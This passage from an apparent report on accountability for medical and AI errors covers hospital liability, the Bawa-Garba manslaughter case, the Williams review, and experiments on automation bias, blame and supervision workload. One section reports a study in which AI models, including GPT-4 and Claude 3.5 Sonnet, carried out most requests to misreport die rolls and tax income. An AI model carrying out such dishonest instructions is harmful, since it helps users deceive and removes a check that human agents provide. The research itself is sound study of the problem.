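Under enterprise liability, the hospital alone would pay for negligent care within its walls, including care by doctors it does not employ. In the sponge case it would owe the full $1 million, and the patient would not have to prove who miscounted. The main argument is that the hospital can correct more of the causes, by training the nurses, adding staff or buying sponges that a scanner can detect. The attending can be more careful with the next patient, but the same untrained nurse will still work with other surgeons.

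The case for personal liability is that only the people in the room can take care at the critical moment. If the hospital always pays, a surgeon might skip the final check more often. An attending who works at several hospitals could also leave each of them to pay for the errors made there. And enterprise liability would push hospitals to supervise independent doctors much more closely, which many doctors would resent. The hospital in *Darling* insisted that it had no power to supervise them, and the verdict gave hospitals a strong incentive to acquire that power.

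The military study offers some indirect evidence on whether doctors stop caring about malpractice claims when somebody else pays them. Under federal law, a family member injured by a military doctor on a base ordinarily claims against the government, not the doctor. Yet doctors on base appear to have done more for patients who could sue than for active-duty patients, after allowing for the usual difference between the two groups. So the risk of a claim against their employer seems to be enough to change what doctors do. Less encouragingly, most of the change was extra testing with no measurable benefit. The doctors may also have worried about an internal review, which an employer can hold regardless of who pays the patient.

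Under enterprise liability, a hospital could still hold doctors to account by retraining them, limiting their privileges or reporting them to the licensing board. It can base those decisions on how a doctor behaved even when no patient was hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually requires an injury. But a hospital, unlike a patient's lawyer, may be reluctant to act against a doctor who brings in many patients.

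In a communication-and-resolution programme, the hospital tells an injured patient what happened, investigates, apologises if the care was poor and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. It is also supposed to correct whatever caused the injury. In the sponge case, the patient might learn about the missing training within weeks, whereas in a lawsuit the hospital, nurse and attending would each have a reason to say as little as possible and to blame the other two.

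The weak point is that the hospital investigates itself, and an injured patient may not know whether an offer is fair. The patient can still go to court, and the programme works best for the patient if a lawsuit remains a real threat. According to Lockett-Amaechi and Taylor, a payment under such a programme counts as a claim reportable to the Data Bank when the patient has demanded compensation in writing. A hospital that makes an offer before receiving such a demand can therefore keep the doctor's name out of the record. That makes it easier for the doctor to be honest with the patient, but the next hospital to hire the doctor will not learn of the payment.

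The deterrence evidence gives little reason to prefer personal liability to these arrangements. It doesn't show that they are safer either, since Mello and colleagues reviewed studies of the level of legal risk, and the military study compared patients who could sue with patients who couldn't. A direct test would compare injury rates in similar hospitals that differ mainly in whether the organisation or the individual pays.

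### Doctors who rely on AI

American doctors who use AI must still meet the ordinary standard of reasonable care. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, doctors are accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute generally assigns a share of the responsibility to the AI system. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that healthcare providers remain the liable party in most states, as Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*.

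A doctor can face legal trouble for following wrong advice from an AI system or for rejecting correct advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few precedents for either, and that mock jurors were harder on radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. In principle, a doctor who overrules a system that is more accurate on average is not automatically negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done for that patient with the information available. But Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by Physicians Practice (2026), thinks AI could eventually redefine that standard. If most radiologists come to use a tool that finds more cancers, a radiologist who refuses to use it may have to explain why.

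In Alabama, a family brought a wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the developer was not liable because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, identifies the case as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. It suggests that developers may reduce their legal risk by stating in marketing and training materials that a tool supports a doctor's independent judgment and does not replace it.

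The licence was a contract between the developer and the clinic, but it helped defeat a claim over a patient's death. Farrag and Saber found that the terms of AI coding tools make the customer responsible for checking the output, and these terms could perhaps work the same way. Such a clause is reasonable if the doctor can check the result, but it creates something very like Elish's moral crumple zone if the doctor has two minutes per scan and cannot see how the tool reached its answer.

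The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to change this. In November 2026, it called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Responsibility would instead fall on developers, vendors, and any hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets contract terms through which vendors pass their liability to others. The AMA argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. This principle would benefit the doctors it represents, but it is also close to the reasoning in *Lewis*.

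AI agents make it harder to say who is responsible for an error, because a doctor may not know why an agent acted or even that it had. Anderson described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI developers over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. He said the health system currently does both. One company, Doctronic, has begun to accept some of the risk by taking out malpractice insurance. It is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, where an injured patient may be able to claim against the insured company as well as a doctor.

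## The conviction of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Insurance can cover a malpractice payment, but not a criminal conviction. In England, a jury can convict a doctor or nurse of gross negligence manslaughter if they give exceptionally bad care and the patient dies because of it. In November 2015, a jury in Nottingham convicted a trainee doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, over the death of a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, at Leicester Royal Infirmary. She had made serious mistakes, but so had other people. The hospital was also short of staff and had a computer failure that day.

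### 18 February 2011

Jack had Down's syndrome, and surgeons had repaired a hole in his heart when he was a baby. The Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba v The Queen* (2016) sets out the evidence from the trial. Jack arrived at the children's assessment unit at about 10.15 a.m., limp and unresponsive after a night of illness. The ward sister, Theresa Taylor, immediately asked Bawa-Garba, the most senior trainee on duty, to see him. Bawa-Garba had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave.

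She diagnosed a stomach bug and dehydration and gave him fluids. In fact he had pneumonia, and the infection had put him into septic shock, which can make the organs fail. An early blood test showed too much acid and very high lactate, both warning signs of shock. An X-ray taken at 12.01 p.m. would have confirmed the pneumonia, but Bawa-Garba was busy with other children and did not look at it until about 3 p.m. She said the nurses had not told her it was ready. She then prescribed antibiotics, which the nurses gave about an hour later.

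She had also ordered laboratory tests at about 10.45 a.m. Because of the computer failure, the results did not reach her in the usual way and she lost the help of a more junior doctor. She got the results at about 4.15 p.m. They pointed to infection and failing kidneys, but she noticed only the infection. One passage of the High Court's *General Medical Council v Bawa-Garba* (2018) gives 4.45 p.m. as the time she received the results, which is probably a slip, because she discussed one of them with a consultant at 4.30.

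That consultant, Stephen O'Riordan, had come for the shift handover. Bawa-Garba told him about the pneumonia and the high infection marker but said that Jack was much improved and "bouncing about". She spoke to O'Riordan again at 6.30 p.m. and raised no concerns.

Staff moved Jack to a ward at 7 p.m. Bawa-Garba had deliberately not prescribed his usual enalapril, a drug that can lower blood pressure, but his mother gave him a dose with the ward staff's knowledge. Both sides at the trial agreed that the drug may have contributed to his death but did not cause it. His heart failed at 7.45 p.m. Bawa-Garba briefly mistook him for a child whom doctors had decided not to resuscitate, an error that did not affect the outcome. Jack died at 9.20 p.m.

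### Who could have changed the outcome

The table shows the position of each person involved and of the hospital. Most of the criticism of the nurse, Isabel Amaro, comes from Bawa-Garba's defence.

| | What they knew | What they could change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bawa-Garba, trainee doctor | Jack's symptoms, the early blood test and, by late afternoon, the X-ray and laboratory results | The diagnosis, the treatment and whether to call a consultant | Conviction, a suspended prison sentence, £25,000 in costs and removal from the medical register, later reversed |
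| O'Riordan, consultant | From 4.30 p.m., the pneumonia, the infection marker and a report that Jack was better | Could examine Jack and change the treatment | No criminal charge |
| Amaro, agency nurse | Jack's high temperature and frequent nappy changes | How closely to monitor him, what to tell the doctor and when to give the antibiotics | Conviction, the same prison sentence and removal from the nursing register |
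| Taylor, ward sister | How ill Jack looked on arrival | Could summon a doctor and oversee the nursing | Charged and acquitted |
| The hospital | Unclear from the judgments | Staffing, computers and rules on when a consultant reviews a patient | No criminal charge, but an internal investigation |

The defence said that O'Riordan had overall responsibility for Jack, much like an American attending of record, but the prosecution charged only the trainee and the two nurses. O'Riordan had received a reassuring summary from the trainee he was supervising. The owner of an AI agent may likewise have only the agent's own report to go on. O'Riordan could have checked the summary by examining Jack, but by then it might have been too late. The prosecution's expert, Simon Nadel, could not be sure that Jack was still more likely to live than die at 3 p.m., let alone at 5.

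A consultant could have made more difference in the morning. The one Bawa-Garba expected was not there, her barrister told the High Court, but another was on call. Her failure to call for help is among the strongest points against her. But the hospital had no system for automatic consultant review, so a consultant would see a very sick child only if someone asked, and in Jack's case that depended largely on the judgment of the doctor who had misdiagnosed him.

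The Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (2018) lists many other problems that the hospital's own investigation found, including failings by nurses and consultants, shortages of doctors and nurses, poor handovers, and computer faults that stopped abnormal results from being highlighted. Bawa-Garba was covering the assessment unit, the emergency department and a ward, on her first shift in an acute setting since her leave. She had expected to work on the general children's ward, according to the BBC's *The struck off doctor*. She worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break.

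### What the jury decided

Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her. They reviewed that decision after the inquest in 2013, and in December 2014 they told her she would face trial. Hassan, Bower and Mellor report in *When medical treatment becomes a crime* that the jury convicted her on 4 November 2015 by a majority of ten to two. On 14 December, the judge gave her a two-year suspended prison sentence, so she did not go to prison.

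To convict, the jury had to be sure that her care was "truly exceptionally bad" and that it had significantly contributed to Jack's death or significantly hastened it. There was good evidence for both. Nadel did not think the first diagnosis was negligent in itself, but he said any competent junior doctor would have seen from the initial blood results that Jack was in shock. An expert for the defence thought the signs of shock were subtle and hard to recognise. The evidence put Jack's risk of death on arrival at 4% to 20.8%, and the prosecution argued that he would probably have survived with proper treatment. His mother, Nicola Adcock, told the BBC that "we should never have lost him".

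The judge told jurors to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault, and said it was not their job to rank the people who may have played a part in Jack's death. They heard about the computer failure and the nursing shortage as part of the defence, but both sides agreed not to show them the hospital's report. The verdict therefore establishes that Bawa-Garba's own care was exceptionally bad, but not that she was the main cause of Jack's death. At sentencing, the judge said there might be "some force" in the comment that she shared the responsibility with others.

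Many doctors thought one trainee had been blamed for the hospital's failures. The BMA (2018), the doctors' trade union, argued that investigations should emphasise lessons for the whole system, not the individual. Bawa-Garba fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because she controlled several of the most important decisions and could have telephoned a consultant at any time. But she could not repair the computers or hire more nurses, and no one who could was on trial.

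### Removal from the register and the 2018 appeal

The General Medical Council (GMC) then asked a tribunal to remove Bawa-Garba from the medical register. On 13 June 2017, the tribunal suspended her for 12 months instead. She had kept working at the hospital until her conviction, and the tribunal accepted that she had corrected her weaknesses and practised safely for almost four years. It thought she was no more likely to fail a patient than any other reasonably competent doctor.

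The GMC appealed, and on 25 January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register. Mr Justice Ouseley thought the tribunal had used the hospital's failings to treat her as less culpable than the jury had found her. The jury had convicted her despite many of those failings, and nobody had suggested that her training in sepsis was deficient. In his view, a sixth-year trainee should have been able to cope with such a day without making such serious errors.

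The Court of Appeal restored Bawa-Garba's suspension on 13 August 2018. It held that the jury's task was to judge her past conduct, while the tribunal's was to decide what would protect the public in future. Exceptionally bad failings also vary in seriousness, and her sentence had been unusually light for the offence. The tribunal could therefore consider the hospital's failings without contradicting the verdict.

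This put Bawa-Garba back on the register, but she could not practise until the tribunal had reviewed her suspension. Her conviction also stood. On 8 December 2016, after a hearing on 29 November, different Court of Appeal judges had refused her permission to challenge it.

*UK Court of Appeal reinstates Dr. Hadiza Bawa-Garba* (Silva, 2018) reports that after the doctor's appeal succeeded, the nurses' regulator said it had no plans to return Amaro to the nursing register. The High Court had said that the decision to strike Amaro off reflected her particular circumstances. Still, only the doctor was reinstated, although both had received the same conviction and sentence for the same death.

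### The Williams review

On 6 February 2018, less than two weeks after the High Court ruling, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked Sir Norman Williams to review how the law of gross negligence manslaughter was applied in healthcare. The Department of Health and Social Care published the results on 11 June as *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018). Williams's panel could not re-examine individual cases or recommend changes to the offence itself.

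One case cannot show how often trainees face charges after a hospital's wider failings, whether prosecuting doctors makes patients safer, or how another trainee would have managed the same shift. Ouseley accepted that equally serious mistakes might not have led to any proceedings on another day, when the hospital's safeguards were working. Nobody knows how many doctors have made such mistakes and had a colleague catch them.

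The review shows that prosecutions are rare. Since 2013, prosecutors had been involved in 151 suspected cases concerning healthcare professionals. Of these, 128 went no further, 16 were still open and seven led to a prosecution, about one a year. The panel thought doctors overestimated their risk, but it attributed their fear to investigations as much as to convictions. Investigations take a long time, and doctors saw little consistency in who ended up in court. Bawa-Garba's case is unlikely to have reassured them, because she was cleared and then charged more than two years later.

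The main recommendations were:

- A working group should write a clear explanation of the offence for coroners, police and prosecutors, and medical bodies should set higher standards for expert witnesses.
- When prosecutors receive a suspected case, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, should be told so that it can consider investigating the provider separately.
- Each healthcare provider should make one board member responsible for ensuring that investigations of unexpected deaths follow national guidance.
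- Regulators should lose any power to demand doctors' written reflections on their work.
- The GMC should lose its right to appeal against its own tribunal's decisions. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, would keep its right to do so.

The second recommendation addresses much of the doctors' complaint, because an outside body could examine staffing and computers while the police investigated an individual. The last recommendation was more contentious. The GMC pointed out that it had won 15 of the 17 appeals that judges had decided by the end of April 2018. Those wins presumably included the one against Bawa-Garba, which the Court of Appeal later reversed.

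The government accepted every recommendation of the Williams review. Wells reported in *Williams Review into Gross Negligence Manslaughter in Healthcare* (August 2018) that officials had begun to convene working groups. Removing the GMC's right of appeal would require legislation, and until then the review recommended that a panel, rather than one official, decide when to use it. A BMJ commentary criticised the review for offering too little meaningful change in procedure to reassure doctors.

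### Whether doctors became less open

British doctors write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, as part of their training and appraisals. Many believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections to convict her. The Medical Protection Society, which represented her, told the Williams review that the jury never saw the statement in her online portfolio. She did share some reflections with the tribunal to show how she had improved.

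Prosecutors told the panel that they could use doctors' reflective notes but were unlikely to. The panel rejected calls to ban the use of these notes in court because no other profession has that protection. The GMC's chief executive, Charlie Massey, disagreed and told Pulse that governments should protect doctors' reflections in law.

The case seems to have made some doctors more guarded. In a Pulse survey launched in April 2018, 351 of 682 respondents (51%) said they had stopped writing reflections for their appraisals or changed them because of the case. Doctors who were upset about the case were probably more likely to answer. A BMA survey of 8,000 doctors found only a quarter were happy to record reflections, according to Pulse's *Half of doctors fear facing blame for errors due to system failings*. But without an earlier figure for comparison, it is unclear how much of this reluctance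 was new.

These surveys covered personal reflections, not the incident reports that hospitals use to find hazards. A doctor might stop writing about a drug error in a portfolio and still report it to the hospital. None of this research compares the number of incident reports before and after the case, so any effect on them is unknown. The Independent reports that the share of doctors unwilling to raise safety concerns rose between BMA surveys in 2018 and 2024, but much else changed in the health service in that time.

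Interviews give a better idea of what doctors stopped writing down. For *Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios* (2021), Emery, Jackson and Herrick interviewed seven trainee family doctors and four trainers in South Yorkshire between March and June 2018. All seven trainees were reluctant to submit written analyses of mistakes and near misses. The sample is tiny, the interviewer prompted six of the trainees to discuss the case, and the interviews took place while Bawa-Garba was off the register. But some trainees in a later study, *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’*, also mentioned her case as a reason to edit what they wrote.

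One of Emery's trainees said that writing about avoidable mistakes had been the most useful kind of reflection, but had stopped doing it. A trainer now advised trainees to include only minor incidents in their portfolios, ones unlikely to have legal consequences. Trainers use the portfolios to supervise trainees, so if trainees followed this advice, their trainers would learn little from them about the most harmful mistakes.

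## Experiments on accountability and blame when people supervise machines

Some British doctors responded to the Bawa-Garba case by writing less about their mistakes. People who expect to answer for their work may protect themselves this way, or they may check the work more carefully. Psychologists have tested, mostly in short laboratory tasks, which of these happens when people rely on machines. Other experiments test whom people blame when a person and a machine fail together.

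### Accountability and automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on accountability in 2000, in which students carried out a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was usually right. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not announce it (an omission error), or to follow a wrong instruction from the aid despite better information in front of them (a commission error). Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, could find only one other published study of accountability and automation.

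These errors were common in a companion experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to an event and which button to press. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

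The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain these errors. The aid also raised correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100, so removing it would have been a poor remedy. Accountability might reduce the errors while keeping that benefit.

The second published study supports this idea. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

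In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing that users were responsible for the final decision did not help them resist bad advice from an AI tool. Showing them several ratings for each candidate, instead of a single score, did help.

Reminding people that they are responsible may be too weak. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI-based hiring, separates accountability from responsibility, which is closer to a duty to complete a task. Someone can be responsible for choosing a candidate without expecting anyone to ask about the choice. A company that enters a sponsor's name in a register reminds that person of their responsibility, but creates little accountability unless somebody will ask questions.

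Wilkins tested whether people need an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in the scores they and their partner achieved, but not detectably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The study is small, and people who think nobody is recording anything may play more carelessly than usual, so it can't show how much of the difference came from expecting an interview.

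### Answering for the process or for the outcome

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished accountability for the process of a decision from accountability for its outcome. The insurance broker's manager, for example, might have to approve 400 deletions that an AI agent proposes. If the manager is accountable for the process, they know that an auditor will pick 20 of the deletions and ask what they compared before approving each one. Under outcome accountability, a director asks only how many customers complained that their records had disappeared.

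The director's measure rewards luck, because a manager who approved all 400 pairs without reading them would look excellent until the son made his claim. The auditor's questions could reveal the lack of checking within a week. But a manager who answers only for the process may learn to satisfy the auditor, perhaps by opening every record for two seconds so that the log looks complete. Outcome accountability leaves the manager free to find a better method, and it works best where mistakes come to light quickly and often.

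Neither kind of accountability reliably improves judgment. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. For this to happen, people need to learn before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also need to feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

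The broker could meet these conditions by telling the manager, before the agent proposes any deletions, that an auditor from another office will ask about the review. If the manager doesn't know whether the auditor likes the project, it is safest to prepare for objections both to deleting a real customer and to leaving obvious duplicates in place. That gives the manager a reason to look closely at the father and son who share a name.

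The manager is more likely to be self-protective after approving the list on Friday and hearing on Monday that the director wants an explanation. By then the manager can no longer improve the decision, but can still look for reasons why it was sensible. Knowing what the director wants can have a similar effect before the decision. If the director has promised the board that the agent will save money, the manager may approve doubtful matches to avoid seeming obstructive.

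Working professionals have shown some of this behaviour. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The experiment did not involve a machine, but an employee who reviews an AI agent's work for an enthusiastic boss is under much the same pressure.

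Many single-owner schemes for AI agents meet only the first of Tetlock's conditions. The sponsor may know about the role from the start, but often nobody plans to ask the sponsor about the agent until it causes harm. By then the sponsor has past decisions to defend, and the person asking may already have an opinion about those decisions.

### Blaming the driver or the car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver, who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

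In one kind of crash, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the secondary driver, with no reliable difference between people and machines. In the other kind, the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. Both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the person more than the machine.

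That gap varied greatly. It was 16.9 points in the first study, which had 786 participants, and 17.5 points in the second. It was 10.7 points when the researchers presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article to 375 people, and only 2.6 points when they repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Even this last gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but few people would notice a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The large early figures probably exaggerate how most Americans would react.

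The presence of a person also reduced the blame on the machine. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame, but only 59.5 when it made the same mistake while a person was supposed to be watching. If juries reacted like this, a manufacturer might benefit from keeping a human supervisor in the car even if the supervisor could do little. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the human in these stories had a chance to prevent the death.

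People blamed the car more than the driver in one arrangement, where the driver was driving correctly and the car wrongly took over. They might likewise blame an AI agent more than its owner if the agent overrode a correct instruction from the owner.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Like the secondary driver, radiologists who use AI are expected to catch the machine's mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient. The researchers warn of an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something the AI found.

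Participants blamed the radiologist less when they had information about the AI's errors. The researchers told some of them the false omission rate, which is the share of scans marked clear by the AI that contain a problem. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. An error rate makes it easier to see that a competent doctor might also miss something, though a defence lawyer would presumably rather present a low rate than a high one.

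Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people read one of two versions of a case. In both, an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. When the radiologist read the scan once, nearly 75% of people thought he or she had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

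The radiologist reached the same conclusion in both versions, so the mock jurors gave credit for the process as well as judging the outcome. But a second reading takes time, and if a hospital requires two readings without reducing the number of scans, radiologists may rush both.

In *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), one of the researchers told Penn State Health News that the negative consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish disagreement might agree with a doubtful AI result for self-protection. Fear of blame could then produce the same mistakes as automation bias, even in a doctor who does not trust the machine.

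### Blame for an AI agent's user

Owners of AI agents usually set a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how this affects blame. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts, and rated the blame on a 100-point scale.

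| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the user whenever the AI had chosen the crime. But they blamed users about as much when the AI had chosen its own goal as when the users had asked it to make money. Many participants seem to have held users partly to blame for an outcome that the users neither requested nor chose.

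In the driving experiments, by contrast, people blamed the human more, possibly because the human had a different role. The secondary driver was supposed to watch and failed to, whereas the user in the bank story had asked for something harmless and had no stated duty to supervise. A company that names an owner gives that person a duty to supervise, so people may blame the owner more than they would blame an ordinary user for the same event. None of these experiments tested this directly.

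Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm, and this reduced how much they thought the user had caused it, but not how much they thought the AI had. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite an experiment in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite research finding that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

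A court can't make an AI system pay, so any blame people place on the system has to be reassigned to others. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 Americans would reassign it. Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as lost data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

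In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted part of its share to the user or the victim instead of assigning all of it to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation method.

That range is wide partly because what counts as shifting blame is debatable. Suppose a participant gives the AI 20% of the fault, the user 20% and the company 60%. Without the AI, the same proportions would give the user 25% and the company 75%. The user's share would rise, but the participant would still blame the company three times as much as the user. If the user's share rose to 40% instead, the user would have taken on all of the AI's blame.

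The researchers also tested whether participants would change their findings once they knew how the fault percentages affected payment. Under one rule, for example, a victim who was even slightly at fault would receive nothing. A calculator showed the sums as participants entered their percentages, but participants rarely moved anyone across the threshold that decided who paid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest making those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly and severally liable. That would protect victims when blame shifts to a user with no money, but wealthier users could have to pay the company's share.

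### Cheating through a machine

The experiments on blame concern unintended harm, but people can also use a machine to do something they know is wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

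In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine, using one of three methods. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to use the machine, had almost the same results.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each number | About 75% |
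| A machine trained on examples | Chose honest or dishonest example data | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Participants who cheated by writing rules had to tell the machine to misreport a roll, for example to report a six when the die showed a two. Those who used the dial could turn it towards profit without stating a lie. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

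The bank story suggests that vague instructions also do less damage to a person's reputation than explicit ones. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the user 86.7 points of blame for requesting the hack and 49.7 for requesting only money. An owner who wants a dishonest result therefore has two reasons to give an agent a target without a method. A company could reduce that temptation by requiring owners to record what their agents may not do to reach a target.

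Most people now give AI agents instructions in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were less alarming. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report the rolls. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask detectably more of it of machines than they asked of humans. In a later game about declaring income for tax, they did ask machines for slightly more cheating, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for humans.

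The machines and the humans differed much more in how often they obeyed. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Köbis and colleagues report that four AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

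A human subordinate who refuses to falsify a report protects the company from a dishonest manager. Without that protection, the company depends more on the owner's honesty and on someone else reading the instructions. But the participants were playing for a few cents and had no employer who could ask them to explain themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a named owner who expected an audit would cheat as often.

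### From an hour to several months

Skitka's students worked for about 67 minutes, during which the aid failed 12 times. The owner of a dependable agent might see one serious mistake in several months. By then the owner may have approved thousands of correct actions and got into the habit of approving them quickly. An hour-long experiment can show that accountability makes people more vigilant for that hour, but not that it prevents this habit from forming. Wilkins noted in 2019 that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last.

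In laboratory experiments, accountable people expect questions almost immediately, often with the researcher nearby. A sponsor may go years without being asked about the agent. Other work also competes for the sponsor's attention, whereas the students had nothing else to do. PsyPost's summary of the cheating experiments, *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, notes that the experiments left out long-term relationships and the possibility of collusion. Either could matter in a company, where a colleague may report a dishonest owner or help hide the dishonesty.

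Hospital records cover longer periods than experiments do, but they lack a control group. The Houston clinicians missed some abnormal scans although they were professionally accountable for their patients. They might have missed more without that accountability, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

The experiments on blame have a different limitation. Awad and colleagues point out that their participants knew the crashes were imaginary, although people's judgments of others may differ less between imaginary and real cases than their own behaviour does. Real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with each other before deciding. Many named owners will answer to an employer long before they face a jury. The employer may know that the owner had 50 other agents to watch, but if the employer assigned those agents, it would have a reason to blame the owner for the failure.

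A company could test the effect of accountability over a longer period by planting harmless errors in an agent's proposals for six months. Before the reviewers began, it would tell a random half of them that someone would regularly question them about a sample of their decisions. If those reviewers caught more errors than the others in the first week but not in the last month, the benefit would have worn off.

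## How much one person can supervise, from operating rooms to groups of agents

A conscientious named owner who expects questions about every decision can still lack the time to check the work. Anaesthesia offers some of the best evidence on this problem. In many American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist (a doctor who specialises in anaesthesia) supervises several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or a resident stays with each patient. Because it is clear which doctor is responsible for each room, researchers can study how patients fare as that doctor's workload grows.

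### Up to four operations at once

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) examined major inpatient operations, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. Anaesthesiologists sign in and out of each case, so the researchers could calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering at once, averaged over the length of the surgery. For example, if the anaesthesiologist covered two operations for the first half of a patient's surgery and four for the second half, the average was three.

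The researchers sorted 578,815 patients into four groups by this figure, matching the groups for similar patients, operations and hospitals. They looked for deaths within 30 days and six kinds of major complication, such as bleeding, infection and heart problems.

After adjustment for risk, 5.06% of patients died or had a major complication when their doctor covered more than one but no more than two operations. The rate was 5.25% when the doctor covered two to three operations and 5.75% when the doctor covered three to four (odds ratio 1.15 compared with the one-to-two group, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.21). If the heavier workload caused all of the difference between 5.06% and 5.75%, it led to death or a major complication for about one extra patient in 145, or roughly 460 of the 67,010 patients in the busiest group.

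Nobody assigned the workloads at random. A hospital that is short of anaesthesiologists on a particular day may also be short of recovery-room nurses, and matching patients by age and illness would not correct for that. But if managers give the simplest cases to the doctor covering four rooms, the study would understate the harm. The outcome data came from discharge codes, which record complications but not whether a doctor in the room could have prevented them.

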